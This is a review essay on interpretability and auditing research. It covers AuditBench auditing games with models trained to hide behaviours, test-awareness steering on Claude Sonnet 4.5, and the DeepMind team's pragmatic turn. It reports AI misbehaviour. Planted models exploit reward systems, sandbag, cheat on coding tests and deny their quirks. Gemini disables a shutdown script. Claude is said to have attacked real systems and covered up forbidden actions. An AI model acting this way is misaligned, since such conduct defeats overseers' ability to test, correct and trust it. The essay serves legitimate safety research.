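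Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, measured simulatability on a much larger scale by using AI models as the predictors. An AI investigator first looked for odd behaviour in a model's responses to ordinary prompts, then edited each prompt in several ways and measured how often the behaviour recurred. For instance, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function in 26 of 30 responses, saying that it returned numbers from 2 to 9 when the real range was 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

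A predictor then read the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also query a tool that reads the model's activations: an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder with labelled features. None of the three tools made the predictions more accurate. The result held for two target models and for predictors from three companies. It also held after Claude Fable 5 spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool.

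The predictors made some use of the tools. Sometimes a tool revealed something useful, such as a memorised association, but sometimes it misled the predictor or missed the relevant fact. The descriptions usually included both the thing the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever a causal link between them. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions included that link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

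Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictors intervene on the model, because a predictor that could change the input or the activations might come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The study therefore provides no evidence about patching or steering. Nobody needs a tool for this exact task, because anyone with access to the model can make the edit and see the result. All three tools had helped investigators in earlier tests, but Karvonen and colleagues point out that those tests used models specially trained to have something to find.

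### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and another group tries to discover what it is. The auditors can usually question the model as they like, whereas the investigator in the *Pando* experiment received a fixed set of cases.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game with a model trained to exploit flaws in the automated systems that score answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the hidden objective. The teams used several techniques, including sparse autoencoder features. In another 2025 game, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. These results favour giving auditors more access, but four teams are too few to show how much the internal tools contributed, and a team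 that knows the answer can't replay the game with different tools.

To get around this, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent that keeps no memory between runs. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or inventing citations about AI safety. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. They also trained every version not to admit the behaviour when asked.

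The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent made 16 attempts per model with each tool. The table gives Sheshadri and colleagues' overall success rates for several set-ups.

| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
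| Chat and text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat and user-message sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and summaries from another AI auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

Text completion drops the chat format and lets the model continue raw text. User-message sampling makes it write the user's next message, and prefilling makes it begin its answer with words the auditor chose. None of the three requires access to the model's internals. The helper model writes many varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results. When the agent had to do this work itself, the three techniques did no better than chat.

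Honesty steering adds a vector to the activations that is meant to make the model more honest. It was one of five internal tools, and how well these worked depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

- On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the five tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average.
- On models that had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training, they made almost no difference.
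- On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points.

In these tests, questioning the model in varied ways beat looking inside it. Part of the advantage is specific to the tests, because text completion prompts a model to write documents and so suits models that learned their behaviour from documents. It succeeded on 86.6% of runs with the easier group of those models. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

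The internal tools did help in some cases. One model was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. On one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoder features about AI governance and criticism of government, and 14 with activation oracles. Prefilling with a helper, which needed no internal access, reached 15. None of the internal tools helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, but user-message sampling did. The model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent could use these as a clue to what to test.

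The agent sometimes failed even when the autoencoder gave it a correct clue. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected test answers. The autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. The agent was Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a stronger one might have made better use of the same features.

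Honesty steering did harm because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. The agent noticed that the steered and unsteered answers differed and followed false leads. A convincing but wrong explanation could mislead a human auditor in the same way. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of studying models' internals.

### Test models that are too easy to read

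A tool's success may also depend on how conspicuously the researchers planted the behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small language models with three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a tendency to mention submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They tried to find the quirks with activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens.

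The results varied widely with the training method, although the models behaved much alike. The usual method is to train a finished model a little more on examples of the quirk. Szablewski and colleagues also altered a small part of the data in one of the model's original training stages, which is closer to how a quirk might arise naturally. The quirks in these models were often harder to find. They were generally much harder still to find in another 96 models, which had learned their quirks by imitating a different model's answers. Sparse autoencoders gave little useful signal, and the researchers left them out of the main comparison.

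Training on a narrow subject apparently leaves traces that are easy to read even when the model is processing unrelated text. Julian Minder and colleagues had earlier found that mixing unrelated data into the training makes these traces fainter. This could explain why activation-reading tools did well on planted behaviours but added nothing on the naturally occurring ones Karvonen and colleagues studied. However, the models in the *Lottery* experiment have only about a billion parameters, and the tasks in the two studies differed. An auditor looking for a planted behaviour has to find out what it is, whereas Karvonen and colleagues' predictors started from a known behaviour and had to judge what would change it.

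Questioning also has a weakness, because it works best on models whose answers reveal what they are doing. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of models with planted clinical biases, such as treating patients differently because of their gender or race. The more often a model's output stated its bias, the more often a black-box audit found it (a correlation of 0.79). Internal tools should be most useful for models whose answers don't reveal their behavior, but in *AuditBench* they did not help with the models trained most strongly against confessing. Either the tools were too weak, or an agent that learned nothing from chat had too little information to interpret their output.

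Developers have an advantage over outside auditors because they can compare a model with an earlier version of itself. Shone and Dunlap made this comparison neuron by neuron and found that it helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. A developer who judged only by the models' lower test scores could have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

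### Investigations of real models

The best-known use of interpretability tools on a commercial model before its release was on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes the case. The model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's usual alignment tests had fallen to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, so it might have been behaving well only because it could tell it was being tested.

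Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic tested this by steering the model. They used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations that represented being tested, then subtracted that direction while the model ran. The rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The team had only a very incomplete picture of the model's internals, but the experiment showed that the original 0% was not reliable evidence of good behaviour.

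As with patching, though, the change may have disturbed the model in other ways, which might explain some of the extra misbehaviour. The DeepMind post calls this a core difficulty with such experiments. One check is to subtract equally large vectors unrelated to tests. If misbehaviour then stays near 0%, disturbance alone is an unlikely cause.

The result also depends on the choice of vector. Several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it more likely to blackmail anyone, one of the behaviours tested. If a team tried many vectors and kept the one that produced the most misbehaviour, the measured rate would partly reflect that selection. It would be safer to choose the vector by how well it suppresses test awareness and only then measure misbehaviour. Even then, 8% would be the rate for a steered model in artificial situations, not an estimate for ordinary use.

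DeepMind's team reached a conclusion about its own company's model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, without looking inside it. The team gave Gemini a series of mathematics problems and said that it would shut down when it asked for the next one. Gemini sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt said "please let us shut you down". Its chain of thought suggested that what looked like self-preservation was confusion, because Gemini couldn't finish the problems and also allow the shutdown. When the team added that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied.

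Changing the prompt was a proper test because the confusion hypothesis predicted the result, while a hypothesis of a strong drive to survive would not have. The model could still have a weak preference for staying on that a clear instruction overrides. The team might have used an internal method to look for such a preference, but they would have had to show that what they found really was one.

Incidents outside the laboratory are harder to investigate. Lindsey (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic's interpretability team has helped investigate several such cases, including a set of cybersecurity incidents and one during cyber testing with the UK AI Security Institute. Lindsey says these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking"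 when it acted, or which circumstances led to its decision.

Nobody planted the cause of a real incident, so investigators have no known answer to check their account against. They can recreate the situation, remove the suspected cause and see whether the behaviour stops, which tests claims about circumstances fairly well. Claims about what the model was thinking are harder to test because an activation can be interpreted in more than one way. A reward-related activation in Claude Opus 4.6, for example, could have represented an instruction rather than a belief. To find out whether the internal tools helped, a company could give the same records to a second team that has no access to activations. If both teams reached the same conclusion, the internal evidence would be useful confirmation but not necessary. With a report from only one team, readers can't tell whether the internal evidence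 was necessary, however good the investigation was.

### Why two leading teams changed direction

Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's interpretability teams both first aimed to work out a network's mechanisms in full, and both have since turned mainly to practical problems. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that DeepMind's team changed direction because it was disappointed by progress towards full reverse-engineering, both in its own work and in other people's. Sparse autoencoders still left large, persistent errors. When a researcher removes part of a network, other parts compensate, as happened when GPT-2 small lost its name movers, and this makes the results of interventions hard to interpret. Models that are readable by design also looked unlikely to become cheap enough for the most advanced systems.

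The models had also begun to write long chains of thought, use other software and act over many steps, which made a complete account of their behaviour even harder to achieve. Some of the new things they did, such as recognising when they were being tested, were worth explaining in their own right.

Much of the post is about how researchers fool themselves. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged its progress by how well they reconstructed activations, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable. The team says it learned far more from trying to use the autoencoders in practice, as when it compared them with simple classifiers for detecting harmful prompts. It now recommends trying the simplest methods first and choosing a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that stands in for the real goal. For example, a team that wants to uncover hidden goals in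 future models could start by finding one planted in a current model. The team also says it no longer considers white-box methods inherently more rigorous than black-box ones.

The post calls reverse-engineering one bet among several, to be judged by the same practical tests as the others. It doesn't say that reverse-engineering is useless or should stop. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post, has been blunter. According to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

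Anthropic's team announced its own change a year later, on December 3, 2026. Lindsey says the team now focuses on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some basic science. He attributes the change more to new needs than to disappointment. Developers rely heavily on reading what a model writes, and this is becoming less dependable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, someone has to monitor their activations instead.

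This argument shows why developers need white-box monitoring, but not that existing methods can provide it. Several of those methods performed poorly in *AuditBench* and in Karvonen and colleagues' study. However, both studies let the investigators read what the models wrote. As that writing becomes less informative, internal tools could become more useful by comparison, even if they don't improve.

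### The case for full understanding

The original reason for reverse-engineering networks went beyond any particular task. In a 2021 paper quoted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), Nelson Elhage and colleagues compared the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They hoped it would explain known safety problems, identify new ones and perhaps even anticipate the problems of models that didn't exist yet. A proxy task can test fairly directly whether reverse-engineering explains known problems, but is much less suited to testing whether it anticipates future ones, because someone has to name the problem in advance.

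One reader made a broader objection in the comments on DeepMind's post, arguing that important discoveries often come from curiosity and that their uses are almost impossible to foresee. The reader's example was Newton, who could not have said how mechanics would change the world, least of all within ten years. Others replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small practical steps, and that curiosity also produced the AI systems people are now worried about. Examples from the history of science can't settle this, because people forget the curious researchers who failed.

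*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues more specifically that internal methods take a lot of resources. If researchers compare them with black-box methods on practical scores, they will keep whichever methods score best, whether or not those methods led to any understanding. They would drop a method that explains a great deal but scores below a simple classifier. The DeepMind team's partial answer is that a proxy task can itself test understanding. For example, a researcher who claims to know why a model refuses a request can predict which small change will make it comply. That protects explanations that soon lead to a testable prediction, but not research that might need ten years to produce one.

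Cammarata disputes this pessimism. He thinks researchers can study the neurons directly and have AI agents run the experiments. If he is right, the disappointing results with sparse autoencoders are evidence against that method but not the goal.

Practical scores would also leave some questions unanswered, such as whether an AI system is sentient and deserves rights. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points out that this is harder to judge because people don't know how models work.

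### Whether usefulness can replace faithfulness

For some purposes, a method can be useful without a correct explanation of why it works. If a developer uses a model's activations to detect harmful prompts and regularly checks the detector against labelled examples, it matters little whether anyone has the right theory, because the checks will show when the detector stops working.

But an explanation can be useful without being faithful, like the imaginary system that highlights punctuation marks whenever the model is wrong. It can also be accurate but useless, as the features about programming contests were to an agent that didn't know what to do with them. If an explanation helps with a practical task, that is some evidence that it is faithful, and stronger evidence if it predicted something surprising. An explanation that doesn't help may only have reached the wrong user or been too long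 to read.

The substitution is least safe where nobody will find out whether the explanation was right, as with a claim about a model's motive in a single incident or about how it will act in a situation too dangerous to test. Past successes are then useful evidence only if the new case resembles the old ones. The DeepMind post gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do extremely well on a benchmark made of such cases but would miss a model that deceives people without writing such admissions.
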